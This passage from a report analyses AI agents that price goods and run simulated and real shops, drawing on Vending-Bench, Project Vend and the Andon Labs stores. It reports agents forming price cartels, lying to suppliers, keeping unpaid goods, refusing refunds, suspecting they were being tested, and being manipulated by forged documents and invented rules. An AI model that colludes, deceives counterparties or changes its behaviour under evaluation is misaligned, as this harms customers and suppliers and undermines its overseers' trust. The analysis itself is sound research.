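In the office tasks, variation in the arguments had no clear relation to success. For example, an agent could look up "Alice" or "alice" and find the same person. Variation in the tools mattered more, with agents completing 90% of runs correctly where the tool sequences were most consistent and 61% where they were least consistent.

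For a pricing agent, the arguments it passes to its tools can matter most, because the price is one of them. An agent in EconEvals might look up past sales, read its notes and set a price in every run, but charge 1.60 in one run and 2.00 in another. A principal who checked only the sequence of tools would find the runs perfectly consistent. The models in this study are also fairly old (the newest are GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4), so the exact scores may no longer apply.

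Clearer instructions may help. Arguments scored 0.72 when the task was well specified and 0.52 when it was deliberately vague, as in a request to help prepare for tomorrow's meetings. An instruction to "set a good price" is similarly vague because it leaves open whether the principal wants profit now, profit later or more customers.

### Sampling noise, wording and early events

An agent's decisions can differ between runs because the model picks its words partly at random, because someone phrased the task differently, or because something different happened earlier in the run. Each cause needs a different remedy.

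The random choice of words is called sampling noise, and users can reduce it by lowering a setting called temperature. Even at a temperature of zero, where a model should always pick the most likely next word, identical prompts can produce different answers, because rounding errors depend on how the computer divides up the calculation and which other requests it is processing.

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs of agents that fix software. Ten repetitions of the same test gave success rates that differed by 2.2 to 6 percentage points, and setting the temperature to zero did not reliably narrow this range. The model DeepSWE-preview solved far fewer problems at temperature zero. With one of the two sets of tools, its success rate was 20% instead of 31%.

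The wording of a question can shift a model's answer in a way that repeating the question doesn't reveal. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) asked six models how much a described customer would pay for flights, apartments and hotel rooms. If a model says the customer would pay at most $200 for one room and $260 for another, it should answer $60 when asked how much more the second room is worth to that customer.

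Ford and colleagues put each question to each model 15 times and compared the averages. Depending on the model, the two ways of asking gave clearly different answers in 42–88% of comparisons and disagreed about which offer the customer would prefer in 2–13%. More repetitions would make each average more precise without bringing the averages closer together, so a pricing agent that estimates demand by asking a model what customers would pay could get a precise but wrong answer.

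If the principal never changes the prompt, its wording causes a systematic error by pushing every decision the same way, as the prompts about undercutting did in the two-seller market. When the wording changes between decisions, its effect adds to the variance instead. Averaging answers to several versions of a question would reduce the influence of any one version, but all the versions could still share an error.

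*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested the effects of repetition and rewording separately for 15 models on research and customer-service tasks. Models often succeeded in one run and failed in the next with the same prompt. Many also did worse when the researchers rephrased the instructions, although most handled technical faults well. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to approach a task.

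An agent's early decisions affect its later ones because each decision, such as a pricing agent's first prices, becomes part of the information for the next. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) estimates that one step off an agent's usual path makes the next step 22.7 percentage points more likely to be off it too. Models differ greatly in how soon their runs diverge. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026), Llama's runs had diverged by the second step in about half of the tasks, compared with 4–6% for Claude and GPT-5.

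An experimenter can separate these causes by saving an agent's sales history and notes partway through a run. Asking for the next price many times from that point measures sampling noise. Rewording the instructions while keeping the history fixed measures the effect of wording. Giving the agent different early histories from the same market shows how much its past affects its price. Business Arena's software can already restart a business from a saved state.

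### When variation is harmless or useful

Small variation around the best price reduces profit only slightly. In the one-seller market, an agent that charges 1.75 half the time and 1.85 the other half loses about 0.6% of its profit. Differences in how an agent words its notes affect profit only if they change its later prices.

Varying its price can earn an agent money if it learns from the results. A seller that always charged 1.80 would see its sales fall if demand weakened, but it wouldn't learn what another price would earn. To learn this, however, the agent has to try prices that are far enough apart to be informative, and it should explore less once it has learned enough. An agent that varies its price by accident has no reason to do either.

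Random exploration can also be very slow. In Bichler and colleagues' market, when both sellers used standard algorithms that learned only from their own profits, prices typically took about 600,000 periods to settle near cost, or more than 1,600 years at one price a day. Language model agents adapted much faster, which let them undercut such algorithms profitably.

Variation is also useful when someone can pick the best of several attempts. With its better set of tools, DeepSWE-preview fixed 34% of software problems in a single attempt, 53% in at least one of five attempts, and 16% in all five. Software tests can identify the attempt that worked, but a seller usually finds out whether a price was good only after charging it. A principal with a reliable demand curve can compare the agent's proposed prices beforehand, but can also use the curve to calculate the best price without the agent.

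## Simulated businesses run over months

An agent that runs a whole business can set every price correctly and still lose money, because it also has to find suppliers, order stock before it knows demand, keep the shelves full, pay its bills and answer customers who want refunds. These tasks also make pricing harder. A drink may sell badly because its price is too high, but also because the shelf was half empty or the weather was cold. A language model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so over a year of trading the agent has to rely on its own notes for the records that no longer fit.

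### The first Vending-Bench

The San Francisco start-up Andon Labs began by simulating a single vending machine in *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025). Each agent started with $500 and had to pay $2 a day to operate the machine. It emailed wholesalers, with a language model writing their replies, and used tools to stock the machine, collect cash and set prices. It could read only the last 30,000 tokens of its history. A run ended after 2,000 messages, or earlier if the agent failed to pay the daily fee for ten days in a row.

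For each product, GPT-4o chose a reference price, the number of units that would sell at that price, and an elasticity. The program then adjusted each day's sales for the agent's price, the day of the week, the month, the weather and the range of products in the machine, and added noise. Sales could not exceed the stock in the machine.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with an average net worth of $2,218 over five runs. One person, who played for five hours without knowing the task beforehand, reached $844. A rough calculation from the published figures puts earnings before daily fees at about $1.40 per unit sold for the person and $1.25 for Sonnet. Sonnet finished with more because it sold four and a half times as many units, over a longer period.

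The worst failures had little to do with prices. In one run, Sonnet tried to stock goods that had not arrived yet, decided to close the business, and tried to contact the FBI when it was still being charged the daily fee. Even in its most successful run, it ordered new goods when it could have restocked the machine from its own storage. Backlund and Petersson found no clear relation between these breakdowns and when an agent's memory filled up, so a larger memory alone would probably not have prevented them.

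### Vending-Bench 2 and its newest scores

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* keeps the $500 and the daily fee but runs for a full simulated year. Sales again depend on price, weekday, season and weather. Suppliers may overcharge, send different goods than promised, or go out of business. Deliveries can be late, and customers can demand refunds. The score is the bank balance at the end of the year, so unsold stock doesn't count. A run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, and Andon Labs normally averages five runs per model.

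The September scores in the table come from that leaderboard and from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), which averaged six runs for each of the three new models. The two November scores, for Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2, come from *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), in which the Chinese news outlet 新智元 summarized a post by Andon Labs. The last column compares each balance with $63,000, Andon Labs' estimate of what a strong strategy could earn.

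| Model | Average final balance | Share of $63,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | $16,484 | 26% |
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | 25% |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | 23% |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | 18% |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | 17% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $9,628 | 15% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | 15% |
| Grok 4.3 | $35 | 0.1% |

Gemini 4 Carbon leads GPT-6 Astra by $970, which is less than the $1,074 margin of error that Andon Labs gives for Astra, so their order could easily change with more runs. Newer models don't always earn more. Opus 5.5 made almost $2,000 less than Opus 5.

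The balances also exclude the cost of running the model. A simulated year costs $810 in fees with GPT-6 Astra and $104 with GPT-6 Sol. Subtracting those fees would reduce Astra's lead over Sol from $1,087 to about $380.

### Where the estimate of $63,000 comes from

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, repeats Andon Labs' figure as an estimate of what a strong human strategy could earn. Andon Labs calculated it by assuming a profit of $206 a day for 302 days, which leaves about two months of the year to get started. Gemini 4 Carbon's profit averages $44 a day over the whole year.

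The estimate did not come from a person playing the game, and the only published human result, $844 in the first version, is far lower. The estimate also depends heavily on what the machine sells. At the first version's profit of roughly $1.30 per unit, an agent would have to sell about 160 units a day to earn $206, about twelve times as many as Claude 3.5 Sonnet sold. A strategy worth $63,000 must therefore involve products with much higher margins, far more customers, or both.

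Andon Labs describes the strategy behind the figure as good, so a better one might earn more. But if generous assumptions made the figure twice as high as it should be, the best model would already earn about half of what a strong strategy could. The figure suggests that agents have a lot of room to improve, but it can't be used as the optimum when calculating regret.

### Buying badly can cost more than pricing badly

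Andon Labs says the top models on its leaderboard did well because they kept using their tools at a steady rate all year and bought goods at good prices, by negotiating persistently or finding better suppliers. It doesn't mention selling prices as a reason.

They don't appear in the reasons for Claude Fable 5.2's twelfth place either. According to 新智元, it placed small orders that did not qualify for wholesale prices, bargained weakly and paid 40% more for the same goods. It also had trouble keeping track of its business. Fable 5.2 suspected that it was taking a test and recalled from the original paper that each product had an elasticity, a reference price and a base level of sales. It treated a supplier's bankruptcy as a set-up and customers' complaints as test questions. Andon Labs thinks the resulting caution explains only part of the low score.

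A small example shows why purchase prices matter so much. Suppose a drink costs the agent $1.25, has a reference price of $2.50 and sells 10 units a day at that price. With an elasticity of 2, the simplest formula that fits Backlund and Petersson's description is

sales per day = 10 × (1 − 2 × (price − 2.50) / 2.50).

The optimal price happens to be $2.50, which earns $12.50 a day. The table shows what different failures would cost, averaged over a year.

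| What goes wrong | Profit per day | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $12.50 | – |
| The agent charges $2.75 | $12.00 | 4% |
| The agent charges $3.00 | $10.50 | 16% |
| The first sale comes 60 days late | $10.45 | 16% |
| The machine is empty one day in five | $10.00 | 20% |
| The drink costs 40% more and the agent charges the new optimal price, $2.75 | $8.00 | 36% |

Paying 40% more for the drink reduces the agent's profit nine times as much as charging 10% too much for it. A higher purchase price cuts the profit on every unit, while small changes in the selling price near the optimum barely affect total profit. The table also shows that different errors can lead to nearly the same final balance, so the balance alone is little help in identifying the error. An agent that charges $3.00 all year ends up with almost the same amount as one that charges the optimal price but opens two months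 late.

### Larger businesses

Three simulations from 2026 involve more products, more places to sell them, or both. In Pan and colleagues' Business Arena, the agent runs a cross-border shop that sells to other businesses. The shop's products, supplier prices and delivery times come from real listings on Alibaba.com. The agent needs approval before it enters a market and faces fines for trading without approval. Shipping, tariffs and commissions can turn an apparently profitable sale into a loss.

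The average final net worth ranged from $20,856 for the weakest of 15 models to $188,488 for the strongest, and 51% of all runs lost money. Pan and colleagues also wrote fixed strategies for the same market, and the best of these earned more than twice the best model's average. It continually updated its estimates of demand and profit, and used them to decide on prices, advertising and new stock. Unlike an oracle, it had only the information available to the agents, so hidden knowledge of customers can't explain the gap. But the researchers had also built the market, which may have helped them decide what the strategy should estimate.

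Pan and colleagues count pricing among the causes of success and failure. The stronger agents protected their margins, while some of the weaker ones gave up theirs. Other weak agents left their money idle or broke trading rules. But agents that charged high prices to fewer buyers could finish with results similar to those of agents that accepted thin margins and sold their stock quickly. A thin margin is therefore weak evidence of underpricing if the agent can soon reinvest the money.

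*E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives agents 100,000 yuan and a year to run up to four online stores. The 6,886 products and 576 suppliers are based on data from the Chinese marketplaces Taobao and Tmall, and about a quarter of the suppliers turn fraudulent. Every action except skipping to the next day uses part of a ten-hour working day. A balance check takes 10 minutes and a message to suppliers takes 30, so an agent that spends longer studying its sales has less time to bargain.

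GPT-5.6 Sol did best of 18 models, with an average of 1,431,425 yuan, while four models went bankrupt in some of their runs. Sol ranked only 16th at avoiding fraud. Claude Opus 4.7 was best at both bargaining and avoiding fraud, but its profits were only average. Fan and colleagues score six skills separately, including bargaining, solvency and learning, but not price-setting, so the scores don't show whether Sol charged better prices, chose better products or simply traded on a larger scale.

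E-Commerce Bench also limits what agents can remember. When an agent's conversation reaches 120,000 tokens, the program deletes roughly the oldest half. This happened about 17 times in an average run. The agent can save up to 20 notes that the program never deletes. When agents repeatedly bought the same item from the same honest supplier, 16 of the 18 models showed no clear sign of getting a lower price as the year went on. The agents may have lost the record of what they had paid, or kept it and failed to use it.

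*AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives one agent 40,000 yuan to run 20 vending machines from a shared warehouse for 180 days. Orders take three days to arrive, stock can expire, and each visit to a machine costs 35 yuan. A fixed rule for managing stock beat four of the five models, which included Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. Shi and colleagues found that agents planned actions they could not carry out, managed their stock commitments badly, and had trouble using sales data to make better decisions. Costs in one part of the business often cancelled out improvements in another.

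### Pricing a machine full of products

AutoVend's demand formula shows how an agent could misprice a whole machine by applying a correct rule to one product at a time. With stock levels and weather held fixed, a product's attraction is proportional to

(price / reference price)^(−ε),

where ε is between 2.4 and 3.5, depending on the location. If W is the total attraction of all products in the machine and U is the weight of buying nothing, the share of potential customers who buy something is W / (U + W). Shi and colleagues' settings imply that this share is about 68% for a typical shelf at reference prices.

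Suppose ε is 3, each product costs 60% of its reference price, and no product has more than a small share of sales. An agent that varies the price of one product will measure an elasticity of almost 3. The textbook rule then gives a margin of one third, or a price 10% below the reference price. But about two thirds of the customers who stop buying that product buy something else from the same machine. The agent keeps most of their money, so it can profitably charge much more if it raises all its prices together.

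| Price of every product | Customers who buy | Share of the best profit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 × reference price | 75% | 64% |
| 1.00 × reference price | 68% | 78% |
| 1.43 × reference price | 42% | 100% |

This calculation leaves out expiry, the cost of visits and any limits on the agent's prices. Shi and colleagues also chose the elasticities themselves. They checked the simulator's sales volumes and product mix against records from real machines, but not how its sales respond to prices. An agent that found the best prices in AutoVend might therefore charge far too much at real machines.

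Stock levels can also distort what an agent learns about demand. In AutoVend, a product with only two units left on the shelf has 40% of the attraction it has with five or more. If an agent blamed the price for the drop in sales, it would have to cut the price by about 26% to restore the attraction, when restocking would have solved the problem. An agent can just as easily mistake a price that is far too low for a good one, because the product sells out and the agent never sees how many more customers wanted it.

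### Finding the cause of a low balance

A low balance shows that the agent ran the business badly or was unlucky, but not that it set bad prices. A good ranking doesn't always reflect good trading either. Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, reports that the top-ranked model in a later Andon Labs test with real money had sold nothing and ranked first only because it lost the least.

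Some causes are easy to find in the logs. The daily balance shows a slow start, and stock records show how often the machine was empty. Researchers can check whether an agent overpaid by comparing what different agents paid for the same goods, as Andon Labs did for Fable 5.2.

Nobody can calculate the best possible result for a year in Vending-Bench 2, partly because nobody knows how far a language model playing a supplier would lower its price. But the experimenters control the demand formula, so they could replay a finished run with the same purchases and stock and replace only the agent's prices with the most profitable ones. The extra profit would be the regret from pricing. A second replay with normal purchase prices would measure how much the agent lost by overpaying suppliers.

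The share of lost profit attributed to pricing can depend on which mistake the researcher corrects first. Suppose the agent in the drink example pays $1.75 instead of $1.25 and charges $3.00. It earns $7.50 a day, which is $5.00 less than it could. If the researcher corrects the selling price first, profit rises by only $0.50, or 10% of the loss, because $3.00 is close to the optimal price for a drink that costs $1.75. If the researcher corrects the purchase price first, lowering the selling price afterwards adds $2.00, or 40% of the loss. The smaller figure is the fairer measure of pricing skill because it takes the agent's actual costs as given.

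Two newer benchmarks make this kind of analysis easier. Pan and colleagues built a tool that traces gains and losses in Business Arena to individual actions. In E-Commerce Bench, fixed rules decide customers' purchases and suppliers' prices, and a language model only puts the suppliers' decisions into words. A replay would therefore have the same customers and bargaining rules. Fan and colleagues also describe RetailBench, a 180-day supermarket simulation that compares agents with an oracle. It has no bargaining or fraudulent suppliers, which removes two causes of a low balance, but stock can still age and deliveries still take time.

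### Cartels, lies and high balances

High balances are also hard to interpret, because agents can earn money in ways their principals might not want. In Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run machines at the same location and can email, trade with and pay each other. In a round with GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3, all three were buying drinks at $1.50. According to Reece (2026), who summarizes a TechCrunch report, Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15. When the others agreed, Sol charged $2.14. This cut its margin per drink from 65 cents to 64, so it needed only 1.6% more sales to gain from breaking the deal.

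Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that Opus 5 broke 11 agreements in these tests, Sol two and Kimi one. The number of broken agreements didn't determine the winner. TechFeed gives final balances of about $7,400 for Sol, $7,000 for Opus 5 and $3,200 for Kimi. Sol and Opus 5 earned much more alone, so an Arena balance depends on the competition as well as on the agent.

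Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Fable 5 was the only one of three models to start a price agreement in the Arena, and that it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of the company's other business simulations. Opus 5 proposed or joined a cartel in all six of its Arena games. Opus 5.5, the next version, never colluded, although it weighed the idea roughly 30 times before deciding against it.

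Agents without rivals can raise their balances by deceiving suppliers. Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a soda, and its supplier had refused to lower the price to $1.00. It told another supplier that it was paying $1.00, and that supplier matched the price. The lie cut the cost of a soda by 26%, which in the drink example would be worth far more than correcting a 10% pricing error. GPT-6 Sol also lied to suppliers and kept goods it had not paid for, and Grok 4.7 refused most refunds. The scoring rewards all of this because it counts only the final balance.

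It is unclear how much of the difference between models comes from such conduct. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that Opus 4.8 behaved better than earlier Claude models and earned less, which suggests that misconduct raises earnings. But in Andon Labs' tests, GPT-6 Sol lied and GPT-6 Astra never did, and Astra earned over $1,000 more.

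## Shops and cafés run by AI agents

Nobody knows a real shop's demand curve, so nobody can calculate the best prices or how much profit an agent missed. But some decisions are wrong under almost any demand curve, such as routinely selling items for less than they cost. Agents running real shops have made many such decisions, often after customers talked them into it. Their shops have also lost money for reasons largely unrelated to prices.

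### Project Vend's first phase

In spring 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a shop that Anthropic and Andon Labs had set up in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop consisted of a small refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for self-checkout. The agent, which Anthropic called Claudius, had to choose products, set prices, keep the shop stocked and avoid bankruptcy. It could search the web, keep notes, change prices at the checkout and talk to its customers, who were Anthropic employees, on Slack. It used email to contact wholesalers and to ask for help with restocking. Andon Labs' staff did the restocking and, without Claudius knowing, also played the wholesalers.

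The shop's net value fell most steeply when Claudius bought a large batch of metal cubes and priced them below what it had paid. An employee had jokingly asked for a cube of tungsten, a very dense metal, and others soon wanted metal cubes too. Anthropic reports that Claudius quoted prices without finding out what such items would cost.

Claudius also passed up easy profits. A customer offered $100 for six cans of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online in the US, and Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind. The missed profit of $85 is about what Claude 3.5 Sonnet made on 70 items in the first Vending-Bench.

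Claudius raised a price because of high demand only once, when it increased the price of a citrus fruit from $2.50 to $2.95. It sold Coke Zero for $3.00 next to a staff refrigerator that had the same drink for free, and it kept doing so after a customer pointed this out. Lowering the price would hardly have helped, because few people pay for a drink they can get for free, so it would have been better to stock something else.

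Employees got a 25% discount. When one of them pointed out that 99% of the customers were employees, Claudius agreed and announced an end to discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. A discount that almost everyone gets is a lower price, and it can take away most of the profit. If an item costs $2.00 and sells for $3.00, a 25% discount cuts the profit from $1.00 to $0.25, so the shop has to sell four times as many to earn the same profit. Claudius also gave some items away, including a tungsten cube.

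Anthropic suspects that Claude was too willing to grant requests because it was trained as a helpful assistant, and that it lacked good business tools. Poor cost information could explain why Claude sold items below cost, but not why it gave items away.

### Seven vending machines

By August 2025, Andon Labs had installed seven vending machines in the offices of AI and related companies and had tried six models. Total sales exceeded $14,000, or about $2,000 per machine. According to Andon Labs' *Safety Report* (2025), none of the agents had made a meaningful profit, even though the company's staff regularly stepped in.

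One agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4, held a "happy hour" in which everything cost $1, including special orders. It agreed to sell a Tesla Cybertruck at that price and offered $50 of store credit for $1. A customer ordered 1,000 of these credits, and the agent let him pay the $1,000 bill out of the $50,000 of credit he was buying.

When someone asked whether the happy hour was financially viable, the agent estimated that the goods would cost about $493,345 and bring in $40. It asked Andon Labs for guidance and then cancelled the orders. The agent could therefore compare costs with prices, but only did so when prompted. Andon Labs also found that reminding agents of their profit goal helped them resist bad deals. Standing instructions were less effective, since agents gave discounts even when explicitly told not to.

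### Project Vend's second phase

For the second phase, Anthropic replaced the model with Claude Sonnet 4 and later with Sonnet 4.5. It also gave Claudius a system for tracking customers and orders, a web browser for checking suppliers' prices, and an inventory list that always showed what each item had cost. Claudius could also collect payment before ordering. A second agent, Seymour Cash, became its manager, and a third took over T-shirts and other custom goods. The business added a second machine in San Francisco and opened in New York and London.

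As the phase went on, weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) attributes much of this improvement to a rule that Claudius had to research the price and delivery time before answering a customer's request for a new product. Its prices went up and its delivery estimates got longer, but both became more realistic.

The manager's contribution is more doubtful. After it was introduced, the number of discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items halved. But refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and both gave up the entire revenue from a sale. The manager refused more than 100 requests to treat customers leniently but approved about eight times as many. It ran on the same model as Claudius and shared many of its weaknesses. Anthropic concludes that the business may have started to make money despite the manager.

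The manager's rules also pushed prices both down and up. In one message, the manager set a quarterly revenue target of $15,000 and banned prices with a margin below 50%. Aiming for revenue leads to underpricing. In the one-seller logit market, the price that maximizes revenue is about 1.58, compared with 1.80 for profit, and charging the lower price loses 11% of the profit. A minimum margin prevents sales below cost, but under the textbook rule, a 50% margin is best only if the elasticity is 2. Where customers are more sensitive to price, the ban would cause overpricing.

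Neither agent noticed that a contract to sell onions at a fixed price was a bad deal for the shop. An employee wanted to fix a price for a large order in January, and the manager proposed 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound, the middle of one supplier's range of $0.50 to $0.80. The shop would pay the difference if the market price turned out higher, and the customer would pay it if the price turned out lower. Even if $0.65 was a good estimate, the shop would on average earn nothing for risking a loss of about $60. The agents cancelled the deal after another employee told them that US law bans such contracts for onions.

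The results can't show how much each change helped. Anthropic kept adjusting the models, tools and prompts while the number of sites grew, and it had no unchanged shop for comparison. The employees who shopped there had also begun to tire of pressing for deals. The happy hour suggests that a newer model wasn't enough by itself, since that agent already ran on Sonnet 4. Testing the price check directly would require two shops that differed only in whether they used it.

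### The newsroom machine

In November 2025, the Wall Street Journal let Claudius run a vending machine in its newsroom for three weeks. The agent started with $1,000 and could spend up to $80 at a time without approval, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic's AI Lost Hundreds of Dollars Running a Vending Machine*. The columnist Joanna Stern, who stocked the machine, described the results in an article that To Vima reprinted.

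The first version ran on Sonnet 3.7 and kept to its rules while only a few people were in the chat, but its resistance weakened once nearly 70 journalists had joined. One journalist spent more than 140 messages convincing the agent that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, and it declared a free-for-all that was supposed to last a day. Another cited an invented company rule and told it to stop charging, so it cut every price to zero. Around the same time, it approved the purchase of a PlayStation 5 and gave it away. By then the agent was more than $1,000 in the red, though the newspaper later returned the PlayStation.

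After a week, Anthropic switched to Sonnet 4.5 and added a manager agent, Seymour Cash. For a while, Claudius refused to lower its prices. Then a journalist produced forged board documents suspending Seymour Cash's authority and all sales for profit. Both agents accepted the documents, and everything became free again.

The second version handled ordinary requests better but was no better at resisting false claims of authority. The journalists misled it about whether the shop was meant to make a profit, not about demand or costs, so better sales data would not have helped. Anthropic and Andon Labs think the long chat history may have made the agent lose track of its goals. Anthropic also said this model had fewer safeguards than the ones it offers to the public. The journalists were trying to break the system, as Anthropic wanted them to, so the losses are weak evidence of what ordinary customers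 would do.

### A shop in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm

In 2026, Andon Labs opened two larger businesses. In each, a lead agent directs other agents that handle purchasing, customer messages and deliveries (Fortune, 2026), while people do the physical work.

| | Andon Market, San Francisco | Andon Café, Stockholm |
|---|---|---|
| Opened | 1 April 2026 | 18 April 2026 |
| Lead agent | Luna, running on Claude | Mona, running on Gemini |
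| Starting budget | $100,000 | over $21,000 |
| Later balance | $60,000 in September | under $5,000 in May |

Andon Market sells games, books, candles and other gifts. Luna chooses the products and sets the prices. Luna predicted a profit within three months, which the founders considered unlikely, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. The store had spent about $13,000 by around the end of April, according to Alex Heath's *What happens when AI runs a store* in Sources.

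By September, the balance had fallen by $40,000, or over $7,000 a month. Revenue was far below the cost of running the model, according to an SFGATE report quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). SFGATE's reporter visited on a sunny weekday afternoon and found no other customers and little worth buying.

Poor pricing may have contributed, but the shop had other problems. Bloomberg Government's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026) reported in April that Luna had ordered too many candles. Customers must pay by talking to Luna on a telephone, even though a human clerk stands at the counter. Andon Labs chose this so that people would experience buying from an AI, and it probably reduces sales whatever the prices are. The clerk who leads the store said, "We're not pushing sales," according to Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run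 store so you don't have to* (2026).

Some accounts are more favorable. Luna reported growing revenue and deals with local artists in *On Running a Real Business*, a post written 13 days after the shop opened, but acknowledged that novelty brings people in only once. In September, Schäfer's *KI-Geschäft in San Francisco* reported that the shop was losing money but that its employees were content.

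The café had a stronger start. Andon Labs told Mona to try to run it profitably, be friendly and easygoing, and work out the details itself. The café took in 44,000 kronor (about $4,659) in its first two weeks. PYMNTS based *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) on this figure, which is revenue, not profit. Two unusual deals brought in 27% of it. One customer paid $952 for 300 coffees to give away, and a start-up paid $317 to have a pastry named after it for three months.

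Both deals were good business. Renaming a pastry costs very little, so the naming deal was almost all profit. But a start-up would have less reason to pay to name a pastry in an unknown café, so Mona probably owed part of this income to the publicity around the experiment.

Brooks (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *The barista is human but an AI agent runs this experimental Swedish cafe*, that by May the café's sales had passed $5,700 but less than $5,000 of its budget remained. Tuutti (2026) reported in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* that by November the café was making fewer than ten sales on most days. On many days, running the model cost at least as much as the café earned in revenue.

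### Where the café's money went

If sales went into the same account as the budget, the café had spent about $22,000 by May. In *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, Landymore (2026) blamed needless supplies for using up over three quarters of the budget. But Brooks reports that much of the money went on one-time setup costs. One of Mona's first tasks was to arrange a $13,000 deposit, which the café may eventually get back. If the deposit came out of the budget, it accounts for about 60% of the spending.

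Mona ordered far too much. It bought 6,000 napkins, 3,000 rubber gloves and 120 eggs, though the café has no stove. When fresh tomatoes kept spoiling, it ordered 22.5 kg of canned ones for the sandwiches, according to an Andon Labs post quoted by Willison (2026) in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*. Some of this waste is less serious than it looks. With 65 customers a day using one napkin each, 6,000 napkins would last three months, so the café had mostly tied up cash it would need later.

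Bread is a more serious problem because it goes stale, like the unsold newspapers in the newsvendor problem. On some days Mona ordered far too much, and on others it missed the bakeries' deadlines, so the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. Even if the average order had been right, the café would still have lost money on both the surplus bread and the missed sales. Mona also missed its main wholesaler's deadlines five times, which led to expensive emergency orders, and it paid $106 in unnecessary delivery fees by placing ten orders with one supplier in 48 hours.

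Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs attributes the ordering problems to Mona forgetting old orders once they no longer fit in the text the model can read. If she is right, better demand estimates alone would not solve the problem.

Weak demand has become the café's biggest problem. Qahwa World's *Two Weeks Into the AI-Run Cafe Experiment* (2026) estimated 50 to 80 customers a day in spring, so sales have fallen sharply even if some of those customers paid together. A likely cause is that the novelty has worn off. The café is also hard to find. Business Today (2026) described a visitor who walked past the entrance twice because the sign was easy to miss.

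Better prices could do little about this. Apart from the two special deals, the café took in about $240 a day in its first two weeks, or $3 to $5 per customer. Ten purchases of that size bring in at most $50 a day. Raising that by a tenth would add at most $5, less than a barista earns in an hour. Mona's prices may still be wrong, but nobody can tell from these figures, because they don't show how many customers would have come at other prices.

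### Human help and missing comparisons

People protect these agents from some of their mistakes. Customers of one vending machine copied the Slack profile of an Andon Labs employee and persuaded the agent to sell them MacBooks for $5 each. The agent never bought the laptops, because a person had to approve the purchase. Andon Labs' staff also approve Luna's significant purchases, according to Moneywise. Without this supervision, the agents' decisions would have lost more money than the shops' balances show.

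Human help also makes it unclear who deserves credit when something goes well. One clerk at Andon Market told IEEE Spectrum that it was almost as if he ran the store and the AI had a checklist. Another employee told Pirate Wires that Luna was "a damn near non-entity".

None of these businesses had a human-run counterpart for comparison, and a person who opened the same café with the same budget and hidden entrance might also have lost money. There are too few sites to separate the effects of the model, the location and luck. More cases may come from Pion, a platform Andon Labs announced in September 2026 that lets other people hand a business over to its agents.

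### Customers who argue for a lower price

Customers in Vending-Bench can't talk the agent into a discount. The simulated buyers in *PrefBench* do haggle, but real customers also invented rules, forged documents and posed as staff. People other than official testers haggle too. A worker at Andon Market told Heath that what customers do most consistently is ask Luna for a discount. They may ask because they know Luna is an AI, so an agent that customers took for a person might get fewer such requests.

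Errors from haggling are systematic because customers nearly always argue for a lower price. The customer who offered to overpay for Irn-Bru was a rare exception, and Claudius ignored the offer. Haggling errors therefore add up over repeated attempts instead of averaging out. If an agent resists 99% of attempts to get something for free, and 70 people each make ten independent attempts, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is 1 − 0.99^700, or about 99.9%.

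Successful haggling by one customer can also lower prices for others. In the newsroom, a single argument led the agent to make everything free for everyone. In Anthropic's office, customers cited discounts Claudius had already given to get their own. An agent's average response to haggling can therefore look sound even when one weak response lowers prices across the whole shop.

Short experiments may miss this weakness. In Cohen and Hage-Youssef's T-shirt study, Claude Haiku 4.5 rarely accepted a price below cost, but its prompt stated the cost, while Claudius often quoted prices without looking up the cost. The journalists also had weeks to try different arguments and could build on one another's successes. An agent that gives in may be making a mistake, or it may prioritize pleasing customers over profit.

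## How to tell a mistake from a different goal

An agent that charges too little may have misjudged what customers would pay, or it may care about the customer's benefit as well as the seller's profit. Both can lead to the same price. In the one-seller market where the most profitable price is 1.80 and half the customers would buy at 2.00, an agent that wanted only profit would charge 1.60 if it believed that half would buy at about 1.68. An agent that knew demand perfectly would also charge 1.60 if it valued each dollar customers save at 60 cents of profit. In both cases, the seller makes 10% less profit than it would at 1.80.

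Sales data would correct the mistaken agent. It would predict that 58% of customers will buy at 1.60, see 83% buy, and raise its price. The agent whose goal includes customers' welfare would keep its price after seeing the same data, because 1.60 is the best price for that goal. To raise the price, its principal would have to change its instructions, retrain the model or forbid low prices. Better data could make this agent less profitable. If it had been overestimating what customers would pay, that error might have offset its preference for low prices, and correcting the error would lower its price.

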